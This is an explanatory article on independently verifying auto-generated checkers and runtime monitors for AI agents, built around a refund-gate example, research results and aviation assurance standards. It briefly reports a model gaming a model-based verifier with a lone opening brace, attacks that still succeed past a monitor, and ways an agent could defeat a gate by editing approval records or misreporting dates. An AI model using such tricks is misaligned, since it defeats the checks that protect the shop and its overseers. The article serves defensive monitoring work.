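# Independent verification of automatically generated checkers for AI outputs

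## What a generated checker is and where it can be wrong

A checker is a program that reads an AI system's output, or an action the system proposes to take, and accepts or rejects it against fixed rules. Some checkers make a single comparison, such as whether the first line of a commit message (the note a programmer attaches to a code change) is longer than 71 characters. Others look up a shop's order records, or replay a board game from the opening to find out whether a move is legal. A checker that watches a running system is called a monitor, and the field concerned with building monitors is called runtime verification. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), the reason to apply runtime verification to language models is that their opaque internal reasoning makes formal verification before deployment impractical, but their outputs can still be inspected.

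Language models now write many of these programs. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model turned the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects into 823 checkers, averaging 43 lines each. Each checker reports that a rule is satisfied, violated or not applicable. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote verification code for each rule in a customer-service agent's written policy. The model or tool that writes the checker is called the generator. Its role is separate from that of the AI system whose outputs the checker reads, even where a company uses the same model for both.

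A constraint is a rule that the output must satisfy, stated before anyone sees the output. The specification states the constraints precisely, and reviewers judge the checker against it. For example, a shop may promise "refunds within 30 days" on its help page, but a specification must also state when the 30 days start and whether the thirtieth day is included.

### Programs and judges

The same rules can instead be given to a language model as instructions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) did this with eight duties of an agent that handles refunds, such as refunding exactly the authorised amount, and asked a model for the verdict. A model in this role is called a judge, and its verdict on the same input can change between runs. This can happen even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9%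 for two small OpenAI models at that setting. Newer judges vary widely in stability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the steadiest of four changed its verdict on 0.13% of items and the least steady on 5–10%. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *RvLLM* that explicit rules need explicit encoding, because a learned approximation stays unreliable in edge cases. Judges can also be exploited. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model in training that got past a model-based verifier by printing a single opening brace.

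A deterministic program returns the same verdict for the same input every time, so its mistakes persist until someone fixes them. But one failing input is enough to demonstrate a fault, and running that input again shows whether the fix worked. A rule such as "within 30 days" suits a program, but "be courteous" does not, because it needs interpretation. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a programmer's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent, writes a program only where it can determine compliance directly, and passes rules that need interpretation to a model.

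### A refund gate with two mistakes

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent answer customers and issue refunds. Before any money moves, a checker must accept the refund under four rules:

- R1: The carrier has delivered the order.
- R2: The request comes within 30 days of delivery, day 30 included.
- R3: Total refunds on the order never exceed the sum paid.
- R4: Any refund above $500 has a recorded approval.

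The policy is invented, but research systems enforce very similar rules. Many of them use τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a monitor to enforce the benchmark's airline and retail rules. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a retail case in which a customer returns a tablet and asks for the $989.70 refund to go to a Mastercard. The policy does not permit this because the customer paid by gift card, so a gate blocks the tool call.

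Asked for a checker for R1 to R4, a generator might return this Python function:

```python
def allow_refund(order, request, approvals):
    if order.status != "delivered":                        # R1
        return False
    if (request.date - order.delivered_on).days >= 30:     # R2
        return False
    if request.amount > order.amount_paid:                 # R3
        return False
    if request.amount > 500 and request.id not in approvals:  # R4
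        return False
    return True
```

The function reads well, but two of its four tests are wrong. On the thirtieth day after delivery, the subtraction gives 30, which satisfies `>= 30`, so the function denies a refund even though R2 entitles the customer to one. Changing the condition to `> 30` fixes this error.

The test for R3 compares only the current refund with the amount paid. Suppose a customer who paid $80 asks for $50 back and gets it, then asks for another $50. Each request is below $80, so both pass, and the shop refunds $100 on an $80 order. To fix this, the function must also read the total of earlier refunds, so changing an operator is not enough.

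Casual testing would miss both errors. A tester who tries day 10 and day 45, then refunds of $50 and $90 on the $80 order, gets four correct verdicts.

### False accepts and false rejects

The second $50 refund is a false accept, because the checker passes an output that violates a constraint. The refusal on day 30 is a false reject, because the request satisfies every constraint. The false accept rate is the share of violating outputs that the checker passes, and the false reject rate is the share of compliant outputs that it refuses. If 20 of 1,000 requests break the policy and the checker passes 5 of them, the false accept rate is 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 requests would give 0.5%, which understates how often the checker misses violations.

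Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers written by 19 language models and found that some of those checkers rejected every solution.

Papers also use "false positive" for either error, depending on what they count as a positive. Yin and colleagues count a valid solution as a positive, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which discusses checkers that assign rewards in training, likewise reserves the term for that error. Bhat and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, count a caught violation or error as a true positive, so a false positive is a false alarm.

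| Work | What counts as positive | What a "false positive" then is |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | a valid solution | a false accept |
| *Before the Model Learns the Bug* | an accepted answer | a false accept |
| Bhat and colleagues | a violation of policy | a false reject |
| Zhang and colleagues | an erroneous output | a false reject |

For the refund gate, "5% false positives" could mean that the gate approves 5% of improper refunds or that it denies refunds to 5% of entitled customers.

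### What "not formally verified" leaves open

A program is formally verified when a machine has checked a proof that, under stated assumptions, the program meets its specification for every input. Most generated checkers come without such a proof. They may still be correct, as many unproved programs are, but their behaviour is unknown on inputs that nobody has tried or reasoned about.

Dang and colleagues required each of their checkers to pass three tests before it counted as finished: one case that satisfied the rule, one that violated it and one to which the rule did not apply. Two experienced engineers then read a sample of 150 and accepted 87.2%, so roughly one in eight had passed its tests but failed the reading. Dang and colleagues take the result as a sign of high fidelity. That may be fair for a benchmark that averages over hundreds of rules, but in a payment gate with four rules,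 one faulty checker would affect a quarter of them.

A proof covers less than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that examines every tool call an agent makes, meaning every request to operate software such as a shop's refund system. They wrote the policies in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and proved that the decision procedure agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what each policy means. They note that the guarantee is relative to a specification that people reviewed, and that it holds only if the monitor's information reflects the real state of the shop and every consequential call passes through the monitor.

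### Four places for error

Those conditions and the proof determine where a checker can fail. The specification can misstate the intent, the code can depart from the specification, the checker can receive incomplete or wrong data, and its verdict can have no effect.

Misstated intent is the hardest of these to detect by examining the program. Bhat and colleagues found a telecom policy that allowed adding "at most 2GB" of data to a customer's plan where the task required exactly 2GB. A checker that followed the text would have accepted 1GB, and comparing its code with the policy could not have exposed the error. They found it by studying records of what agents had done. Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, recalls formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee held only for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. The refund policy is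 also unclear in places. For example, R3 does not specify whether "the sum paid" includes the delivery charge, and a generator will choose one reading without flagging the choice.

Both mistakes in the refund function are places where the code departs from the specification, which is clear on day 30 and on the total. Code can also depart from a specification by adding a condition that no rule contains. In one banking task that Yin and colleagues examined, the generated checker's list of permitted operations left out a query that only read a customer's dispute history. The task allowed the query, but the checker treated it as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions.

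A checker with correct code can still give a wrong result if its data is wrong. Zhang and colleagues let experts write rules such as the Singapore ban on chewing gum on railway premises, and a language model then reads a passage of text and extracts who is on the train and who is chewing. If the model misreads the passage, the rule is applied to false facts. The risk is smaller when the data has a fixed structure. Bhat and colleagues report extraction errors in 0.04% of the positions in a maze puzzle and in none of some 14,600 tool calls. Missing data can also lead to wrong results. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because its checking code counted skipped tests as passed, and another task because a browser that failed to start looked the same as one that showed no sign of an attack. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by failing closed, so that a missing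 or malformed fact leads to a refusal.

Timing can also make a checker fail. Suppose a programmer repairs R3 so that the function adds earlier refunds to the current one. If two $50 requests arrive together and the gate checks both before the database records either, it finds a previous total of zero each time and allows both. The shop still loses the money, even though the repaired code agrees with the specification. Sankar and colleagues' monitor records a reservation before an accepted call runs, so the next decision can count pending refunds.

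A checker can also reach the right verdict and report it wrongly. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents built checkers for the answers of automated reasoning tools and proved them correct. A test with deliberate faults then showed that a version with its two exit routines swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it correctly rejected something. Verdicts can get lost, too. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) ran a language model as a checker for comparison with its deterministic verifier, and counted any unreadable reply as "no flag". A monitor that treats a missing verdict as approval behaves the same way, which engineers call failing open. Finally, a gate can't stop harm that doesn't pass through it. A refund gate, for example, won't stop the agent from promising a customer money in the chat. With the monitor of Sankar and colleagues in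 place, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Who checks the checker?

A shop worried about its refund gate might have a second program test it. That program can be wrong too, and so can whatever tests it. Cook quotes Juvenal's question about who will watch the watchmen, then asks who watches *their* watchers. Adding more layers can't end this regress with certainty. It stops where people decide to trust something, and they can control how much they trust it and on what grounds.

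The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be right and that nothing else checks. Part of the practical answer is to shrink it until people can examine what is left. Proof assistants such as Lean do this with a small core, the kernel, that checks every proof, so nobody has to trust a proof's author, human or machine. The kernel could still have a bug, but Cook thinks it is far more likely that someone has proved the wrong thing, and the telecom policy above supports his view. Philipp attaches to each program a written list of what must still be trusted, including the routines that read input and print verdicts, and the human review of the specification.

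For the refund gate, the list would include the wording of the four rules, the function, the order database, the clock, and the payment software that waits for the verdict. Some design choices keep the list short. If the payment system accepts instructions only from the gate, the agent can't bypass it, so nobody has to trust the agent to ask permission. If the gate reads approvals from the company's own records, it doesn't rely on the agent's claim that a manager agreed.

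Verifying a checker also involves gathering evidence that its generator did not produce. A generator that interprets "within 30 days" as excluding day 30 will naturally write a test that expects a refusal on day 30, and the faulty checker will pass it. Yin and colleagues found that models tried their checkers only on solutions that shared the checkers' mistaken assumptions. Other AI-built systems can have the same problem. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), an AI-built retail service agent passed all ten tests its builder had devised, then failed two-fifths of a test set the builder had not seen.

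Philipp's rule is that "evidence produced by an agent about its own work does not count." In his system, a separate agent repeats every check from a clean start before anyone relies on the result. He reports that this separation has limits. The tools that enforce the rules run under the same computer account as the agents they restrain, and when he planted defects to test the tools, faults got past them in six places, which he then repaired. A first check of the refund gate can be much simpler. A colleague who has the four rules and has never seen the function can write down the expected verdicts for days 29, 30 and 31, and for a second refund on the same order, before running it.

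## How checkers are generated and what their built-in tests show

Generators usually run the first version of a checker on some examples, return the failures to the model for correction, and release the checker once it passes. The strength of that pass as evidence depends on who decided the correct verdict for each example. Current generators start from written rules, a program's existing tests, labelled outputs, or the responses of a system that already enforces the rules.

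### From written rules to code

Like the refund function, the 823 checkers in Dang and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-CC, came from written rules. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each project's contributor documentation and copied out every obligation as a separate rule, with its source sentence. This produced 1,759 rules. The model then removed rules that leave nothing to inspect or do not bind a contributor, leaving 989, and set aside those that were only recommendations, leaving 823. One of the researchers approved the list of pages and compared the extracted rules with their source sentences before the model continued.

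The model turned each remaining rule into a Python function with two parts. The precondition selects what the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made, and the postcondition checks whether each item complies. If the precondition selects nothing, the function returns "not applicable" instead of a pass, so an agent gets no credit for rules that didn't apply to its work.

In the refund gate, the precondition of R4 would select refunds above $500, and the postcondition would check for a recorded approval. The split helps a reviewer because each part can fail separately. A precondition that selected refunds of $500 or more would wrongly require approval for a refund of exactly $500. If it excluded refunds paid to gift cards, a $900 gift card refund could go out without approval, and the checker would not flag it.

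The model also wrote the test cases and revised any checker that gave a wrong verdict on them. There are 2,603 cases, and 767 of the 823 checkers have all three types: satisfied, violated and not applicable. Some of the other checkers cannot have all three. For example, 29 need evidence missing from the stored record of an agent's work, such as the result of a full test run, so their cases show only that the checker withholds a verdict.

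Built-in test cases can miss a flaw in a checker, as happened with one for Django commit messages. Django, a web framework, asks contributors to write the subject line of a commit in the past tense and end it with a period. Many subject lines open with a ticket reference such as "Fixed #123 --", so the checker looks at both the first word of the line and the first word after the reference. It accepts the tense if either word ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular verbs. Because "Fixed" is itself in the past tense, a subject line that opens with it passes the tense check even when the verb after the reference is wrong, as in "Fixed #123 -- Add truncation." The checker's five test cases don't expose this flaw, because the one for the wrong tense has no ticket reference.

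The gap showed up when Dang and colleagues ran the checker on 3,685 commits by agents and compared its verdicts with a reader's. After they set aside 24 commits whose verb looks the same in both tenses, the checker and the reader agreed on 3,647 of 3,661, or 99.6%. Thirteen of the 14 disagreements were false accepts of this kind. The 99.6% includes compliant subjects, so it is not a false accept rate. It also depends on how these agents write. In a project whose contributors habitually wrote "Fixed #123 -- Add", the same checker would be wrong most of the time.

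This checker is one of 529 that Dang and colleagues label approximate, because the documentation leaves part of the rule open and the code tests for a visible sign of compliance. The other 294 are exact, such as a checker for a line-length limit. Each approximate checker includes a note on what the sign is and in which direction it can mislead, so a reviewer knows where to look first.

The audit by two engineers gives a better estimate of the error rate than the test cases do. Each engineer worked without seeing the other's verdicts or those of an earlier review by the model. Of the 150 checkers they read, one engineer accepted 135, the other accepted 128, and both accepted 127. The 87.2% acceptance rate is the average of the two engineers' rates, weighted for the size of each project, with a 95% confidence interval of 82.1% to 92.3%. The rate drops to 83.7% if both engineers must accept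 a checker.

No checker in the sample failed any of its own test cases, so rerunning them would not have exposed any of the faults the engineers found. Most of these faults were preconditions that selected cases the rule doesn't cover. A single "not applicable" example can easily miss such a fault because it tests only one case outside the rule and doesn't test the boundary.

Dang and colleagues also applied the checkers to 8,000 agent runs on real work, but 304 of the 823 rules were never relevant in any of them. The runs therefore provide no evidence for or against the checkers for those rules.

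Some generators write in a restricted rule language instead of Python. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) defined a language in which each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to test and the action to take. They then asked o1, an OpenAI model, to write rules in it. For household robots, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was hazardous (precision), but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards (recall). Generated rules also identified 87.26% of risky code and kept self-driving vehicles within traffic law in five of eight scenarios.

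### From existing tests to runtime checkers

Programmers have often already written tests that record how a system should behave. Each test runs one scenario and compares the result with the expected one. In *FlyCatcher*, Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generalise such tests into checkers that watch a running system. They took 400 tests from Zookeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, four large Java systems that store or coordinate data across many machines.

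One Zookeeper test adds an item called "child" to a node, removes it and checks that the list is empty. A useful checker must work for any number of items with any names. The model therefore writes code that keeps its own record of additions and removals, called a shadow state, and compares the system's list with this record after every change. A checker for R3 could keep its running total of refunds in the same way.

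Souza and colleagues withheld the code of the tested methods from the model that writes the checker, so that it would not simply copy the implementation. If it copied a bug, the checker would accept the system's wrong answer.

Each checker then goes through two rounds of validation. The tool first examines the code without running it. The checker must parse, contain at least one assertion (a statement that raises an alarm when its condition is false), and refer only to methods that exist in the system, by their full names. The tool then runs a set of the system's tests with the checker switched on. It rejects a checker that makes a test fail, changes the system's state, or makes the tests run for more than 30 minutes. The tool sends the error message back to the model, which can try up to 125 times, but stops earlier if the same kind of problem persists.

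With Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, only 48 of the 400 tests produced a valid checker without this feedback. Feedback from the code examination raised the number to 190, and adding feedback from the test runs raised it to 334. Souza and colleagues then ran each system's entire test suite with the checkers on, and 34 of the 334 checkers failed. The failures were uneven across systems, with one among the 78 checkers for Cassandra and 16 among the 90 for HBase.

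Souza and colleagues call the remaining 300 correct, but the tests could detect only false rejects. The tests ran on software that passes them, so a checker could fail only by rejecting correct behaviour. A checker that asserts only that a list has zero or more members would also pass, because that assertion is always true.

To test whether the checkers detect errors, Souza and colleagues made copies of Zookeeper, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault. The tests they had started from ran the faulty code in 3,366 mutants but missed 1,822 of them. With the 80 Zookeeper checkers switched on, the same tests caught 26 of those 1,822, or 1.4%. The figure is low partly because some of the missed mutants gave the checkers no error to detect. Of the 30 that Souza and colleagues inspected, 18 behaved exactly like the original program, and in the other 12 the tests never triggered the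 fault. An older tool, T2C, caught only five of the 26, so they conclude that their tool detects 5.2 times as many. But they ran T2C only on mutants that their own checkers had already caught, so the comparison leaves out any that T2C alone would have found.

Souza and colleagues also measured false alarms on a cluster of five machines with deliberate network faults, running each checker for five minutes. The Zookeeper checkers raised 169 alarms in about 5.5 million calls, a reported rate of 0.00003. Over 400 minutes of testing (80 checkers at five minutes each), that is an average of one alarm about every two and a half minutes. The total does not show whether one bad checker raised all the alarms, in which case removing it would solve the problem. The Cassandra checkers raised no alarms in 37,600 calls. In both systems, more than half the checkers never ran, so the trial did not test them.

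### From labelled examples

Sometimes people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but nobody has written down a precise rule. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from a task description and a set of model outputs, each labeled right or wrong. It returns one to six short Python functions and a rule for combining their results.

A language model first drafts up to three sets of functions. The system then picks a promising set and shows the model the code, with ten outputs that the code wrongly accepted and ten that it wrongly rejected. The model lists loopholes, excessive restrictions and missing checks, then edits the code in a separate call. The system scores each new version on all the labelled outputs and repeats the cycle 20 times.

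The score is F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. Here precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall is the share of right outputs that the checker accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, but F1 is a poor substitute for the false accept and false reject rates. If half the outputs are right, a checker that accepts everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is about 67% even though its false accept rate is 100%.

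Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report F1 on four benchmarks, which contain 60 mathematics problems, 182 programming problems, 240 tasks that need several tool calls and 300 instruction-following tasks. On the tool-call tasks, the search raised the F1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers from 55.6 to 96.4 and of GPT-5.4's from 30.1 to 85.1. It did not improve Claude Haiku 4.5's checkers for the programming problems, which stayed at 37.8.

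Those scores come from the same examples that guided the search. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tried 27 combinations of search settings and reported the best result for each model and benchmark. They do not describe holding back any examples for a final test. They did apply the finished checkers to another model's answers to the same tasks, which is a partial check. GPT-5.4's checker for tool calls dropped from 85.1 to 49.7, the same score its unrefined first draft got on those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 96.4 to 74.3. Some checkers transferred well, such as GPT-5.4's for programming problems, which went from 79.6 to 78.7.

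The published code suggests why a checker might not transfer. The best checker for the tool-call tasks, many of which involve travel bookings, rejects any final answer that contains phrases such as "please clarify" or "unable to find". Those phrases tend to accompany failure in the benchmark, and a generator that learns from labels can produce a checker that looks for such patterns instead of what the rule prohibits. But a real booking agent sometimes has good reason to ask a customer for a missing date, and no rule forbids it.

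These checkers also depend on a language model after they are generated, because a model has to extract the fields that the Python functions read, such as "final answer", from each output. The best checker for the mathematics problems accepts an answer only if it matches a field called "reference answer". The published extraction prompt includes the problem and the output but no answer key, so the reference is probably the model's own solution. If so, the check is deterministic only after a model has produced the answer that the program treats as correct.

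*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also learns from labels, but it starts from an expert's rules written in AgentSpec's language. The labels mark whole records of an agent's actions, called traces, as safe or unsafe. The system also needs a library of predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of an action such as "calls the network" or "reads credentials". Each of the two areas studied had 16 to 24 predicates.

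In each round, the system lists the traces that the current rules misjudge. It then looks for predicates that distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, using inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest logical condition separating two groups of examples. It uses these predicates to try edits that add a condition, an exception or a new branch to a rule, or remove a condition. It keeps the best edit if the score improves.

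Ma and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks every network call. It wrongly stops nine scripts that only fetch software packages, so the system adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that sends credentials out by a different route, so the system extends it to cover any action that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. The resulting rule is short, and a person can read and correct it.

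The comparison with expert rules shows that human authorship does not guarantee accuracy. Ma and colleagues count unsafe traces as positives, so their false positives are false rejects. On code execution, the expert rules had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.544. They missed one unsafe trace, but 31 of their 68 alarms were false. For household robots, the expert rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe traces. The learned rules missed no unsafe traces on code execution and raised two false alarms. For the robots, they missed three unsafe traces and raised four false alarms.

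The counts are inconsistent with Ma and colleagues' description of these figures as results on traces held back from learning. On code, the expert results imply 38 unsafe traces and the learned results imply 48, although both should come from the same test set. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, which would leave none to learn from. The learned rules' F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, are also identical to the scores Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the traces used in learning.

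In a separate, more informative experiment, Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%, about 57 traces for code and 30 for robots. The rules for code had a recall of 0.917 and raised no false alarms. Those for robots had a recall of 0.889 and a precision of 0.800. The false accept rates were therefore about 8% and 11%, but with so few traces, one more miss would change either rate by several points. The code test was also easier than it might seem, because a language model wrote the 100 safe code traces from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates, the same properties from which the system builds its rules.

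### From an environment's feedback

A program that runs a board game already enforces the rules, so a generator can try moves and see which ones the program rejects. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used this feedback to stop a language model from making illegal moves. In a chess competition between AI systems, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model.

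The generator, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the text a game displays and the game's verdict on each attempted move. It writes one function that proposes moves and another, `is_legal_action`, that accepts or rejects them. During play, the language model chooses a move, and if `is_legal_action` rejects it, the surrounding program prompts the model again with a warning. Lou and colleagues removed any list of available moves from the displayed text so that the code could not copy the answer.

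In training, ten copies of the game run for up to 1,000 steps each and stop if the code crashes or makes an illegal move. The system gives the model up to five of the failures, and the model revises the code. A search procedure selects which version to improve next. Training ends when every move is legal or time runs out. Training took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for standard chess.

Lou and colleagues then tested each finished program from ten new random starts, running 1,000 steps from each. Every move was legal in all 145 games. This is the strongest result of any route, because the test positions were new and the game itself determined which moves were legal. They had excluded nine games with free-text moves, such as the conversation game Mafia, where "legal" would be harder to define.

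The 100% score does not measure whether a checker blocks legal moves. In the training loop, the model revises `is_legal_action` when the function allows a move that the game rejects. When the function correctly rejects a move, the model revises only the function that proposes moves. Lou and colleagues describe no correction for a legal move that `is_legal_action` rejects. A chess checker with no code for castling could therefore block every attempt to castle and still score 100%.

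Results from actual play offer some indirect evidence that the checkers allow most good moves. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. That win rate would be hard to reach if the checkers blocked many good moves, but blocking an occasional rare one would barely affect it.

The method also requires mistakes to do little harm and be immediately visible. A game can reject thousands of invalid moves without harm, but a shop that tried to learn R3 by overpaying customers would lose money and might not notice its errors right away. A payment provider might reject a refund larger than the original charge, but it has no information about the shop's 30-day limit.

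### Where the expected verdicts come from

*AutoCode* (2025), a system that prepares programming contest problems, shows the limit of built-in validation most clearly. The same language model writes both 40 test cases, each with an expected verdict, and three candidate checkers. The system then keeps the checker that scores best on those cases.

Choosing the candidate that passes the most tests works well against slips, because a candidate with a typing error or a forgotten condition will probably lose to another. It does not work against a misreading of the rule. If the model wrongly excludes day 30 in the tests and in two of the three candidates, those two score 40 out of 40. The third candidate, which applies the rule correctly, fails the test for day 30 and scores 39, so the system discards it and keeps a wrong checker with a perfect score.

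When the same model writes a checker and its test cases, the score measures how well the two agree. Even 400 cases would not expose a misreading of the rule if they were all based on that misreading. Using a different model could help if it interpreted the rule differently, though models can share mistakes.

SWE-CC has the same weakness until the engineers read the checkers, because the model decides what each test should expect, even though the rules come from people outside the generator. The other routes take their verdicts from outside the generator, whether from programmers, whoever labelled the examples, or the game. An outside source helps only with the kinds of error that the validation looks for. The refund function illustrates this with its false reject on day 30 and its false accept of a second $50 refund.

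| Route | Source of expected verdicts | Would it expose the refusal on day 30? | Would it expose the second $50 refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules (SWE-CC, AutoCode) | The model that writes the checker | Only if the model reads the rule correctly in its tests | Only if the model thinks of testing a second refund |
| Existing tests (FlyCatcher) | The system's programmers | Yes, if a test pays a refund on day 30 | No, because a checker that stays silent passes |
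| Labelled examples (AutoPyVerifier, AutoSpec) | People or a benchmark's grader | Yes, if the examples include day 30 | Yes, if the examples include repeated refunds and the data shows earlier payments |
| Environment feedback (AutoHarness) | The game program | No, because the loop does not correct blocked legal moves | Yes, if the environment refuses the payment |

If a shop generates its gate from the written policy and its staff have been deciding refunds by hand, it can add their past decisions as an outside source with little extra work. These decisions are labelled examples, although staff also make mistakes, and a disputed case may show that the policy is unclear. The shop should keep some of these decisions away from the generator, because a checker's score on examples that shaped its code is weak evidence of how it will handle new requests. The reserved cases should also include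 requests on day 30 and second refunds on the same order, both of which may be rare in ordinary records.

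## How safety-critical monitors are independently reviewed

A shop can test its refund gate against past decisions that the generator has never seen. It must still decide how strict the review should be and who should do it. Industries that put software in aircraft, chemical plants and cars have written rules for both. The more harm a failure could cause, the stricter the review must be and the more independent the reviewers must be of the developers.

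### A simple monitor around a complex function

Aviation engineers give each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, from the loss of the aircraft at Level A to no effect on safety at Level E. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists objectives for each level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the totals as 71 for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, expects a developer to satisfy every objective for the assigned level (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*).

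Testing also becomes more thorough at the higher levels. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself. The line for R4 in the refund function has two conditions, an amount above $500 and a missing approval, so Level A would require three test requests. The function should reject $600 without an approval and accept both $600 with an approval and $400 without one.

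Tests could reach full coverage at Level A and still miss both mistakes in that function. Requests on day 10 and day 45 produce both outcomes of the R2 check, and coverage cannot measure the missing code for earlier refunds. DO-178C therefore measures coverage over tests that engineers derive from the requirements, including boundary values such as day 30.

Engineers have trouble getting machine-learned software to meet the upper levels. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, report that there is no broadly accepted way to determine how often such a component fails or to demonstrate its assurance. They examine runtime assurance, which surrounds the untrusted component with trusted parts. A monitor observes the component, and when it detects a condition that could become unsafe, a switch hands control to a simpler alternative that engineers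 can assure by ordinary means. The monitor, the switch and the alternative must carry a higher level than the component. In the aviation practice they describe, the monitor may be at Level A and the complex function at Level C.

The most complicated part then gets the lighter review, because safety depends on the simple parts. In the shop, the agent is the complex function, `allow_refund` is the monitor and the payment software is the switch. The alternative is to refuse the refund and pass the request to a member of staff. The shop loses no money if `allow_refund` catches the agent's mistake, but it does if `allow_refund` approves a refund it should have refused. The ten lines of `allow_refund` should therefore be reviewed more strictly than the agent.

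Fenn and colleagues note that designers must also consider how often the system will fall back on the alternative. If false rejects send 200 requests a day to two employees, those employees may start approving them unread. The shop would then lose its protection even if the gate's false accept rate were acceptable.

### When a monitor justifies a lighter review

Engineers take "assurance credit" when they give a function a lower assurance level because a monitor guards it. Fenn and colleagues set out the conditions that current aviation processes impose when the monitor is at Level A.

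The guarded function must still meet at least Level C, and a project can take the credit only once. If the shop has already assigned its whole refund system a low level because the accounts team reconciles payments every night, it cannot use the gate to lower the agent's level again. The agent still needs review even when a gate guards it. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether machine-learned functions can meet even this reduced requirement.

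The monitor must also detect every failure of the function under all operating conditions. This is hard for a monitor that guards a vision system, because many monitors that look for unfamiliar images are themselves machine-learned, and nobody can list in advance the unexpected situations in which the system will fail. A refund gate has an easier task, because R1 to R4 define a failure and order records have fixed fields. For those rules, the gate meets the condition if its false accept rate is zero. But the credit covers only those rules. The gate cannot detect wrong advice about a warranty, for example, so the shop needs other grounds for trusting the agent's warranty advice.

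A failure of the guarded function must also not cause the monitor to fail, so engineers isolate the two. An agent that can edit the approvals table can defeat R4 without touching the gate's code, and one that sends thousands of requests a second might exhaust the gate's memory. Engineers can prevent both by running the gate as a separate service with its own memory limit and denying the agent write access to the records the gate reads.

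Isolation does not prevent the agent and the gate from making the same mistake for the same reason. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend safety monitors to reduce the trust that machine-learned parts need. They also warn engineers against assuming that failures are independent, and advise them to use, where possible, experimental data on how failures coincide.

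Suppose the agent proposes 20 improper refunds in every 1,000 requests, and the gate has a false accept rate of 5% on a set of test cases. If that rate also held for the agent's proposals, the gate would let through one improper refund per 1,000 requests. But suppose ten of the 20 arise because the agent reads "30 days" as 30 working days, and the model that wrote the gate read it the same way. The gate then passes all ten, plus 5% of the other ten, for a total of 10.5 improper refunds per 1,000 requests. This problem would not show up in the test results if the test cases included few requests between day 31 and the thirtieth working day.

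The data that reaches the monitor needs the same care. Machine-learning systems usually include ordinary code that prepares inputs and tidies outputs, and Fenn and colleagues say it is tempting to let the monitor use the prepared inputs. If it does, the code that prepares them needs the same level of assurance as the monitor, because an error there can mislead the monitor. In the refund example, if the agent fills in `request.date` from its conversation with the customer, it could report a request made on day 40 as one made on day 28, and even a perfect gate would approve it. The shop can avoid this by taking the date from its server. The routine that converts the carrier's timestamps into delivery dates still needs the same level of review as the gate, since a time-zone error could move a delivery at 11 p.m. to the next day.

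Reviewers need a way to record how far a monitor meets such conditions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, including one for a monitor. Each argument connects a claim to its evidence and lists "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the claim. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe the claim is false, such as the second $50 refund on an $80 order. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim but leaves open whether it is true, such as the discovery that the generator wrote every test. The developer must answer each defeater with a change or more evidence. This format also suits a small gate, because the reviewer can sign off on a specific argument instead of a general statement that the gate looks correct.

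### Who must be independent of whom

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation to run the review, choose what to examine and report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review budget, so they cannot stop a review by cutting its funds.

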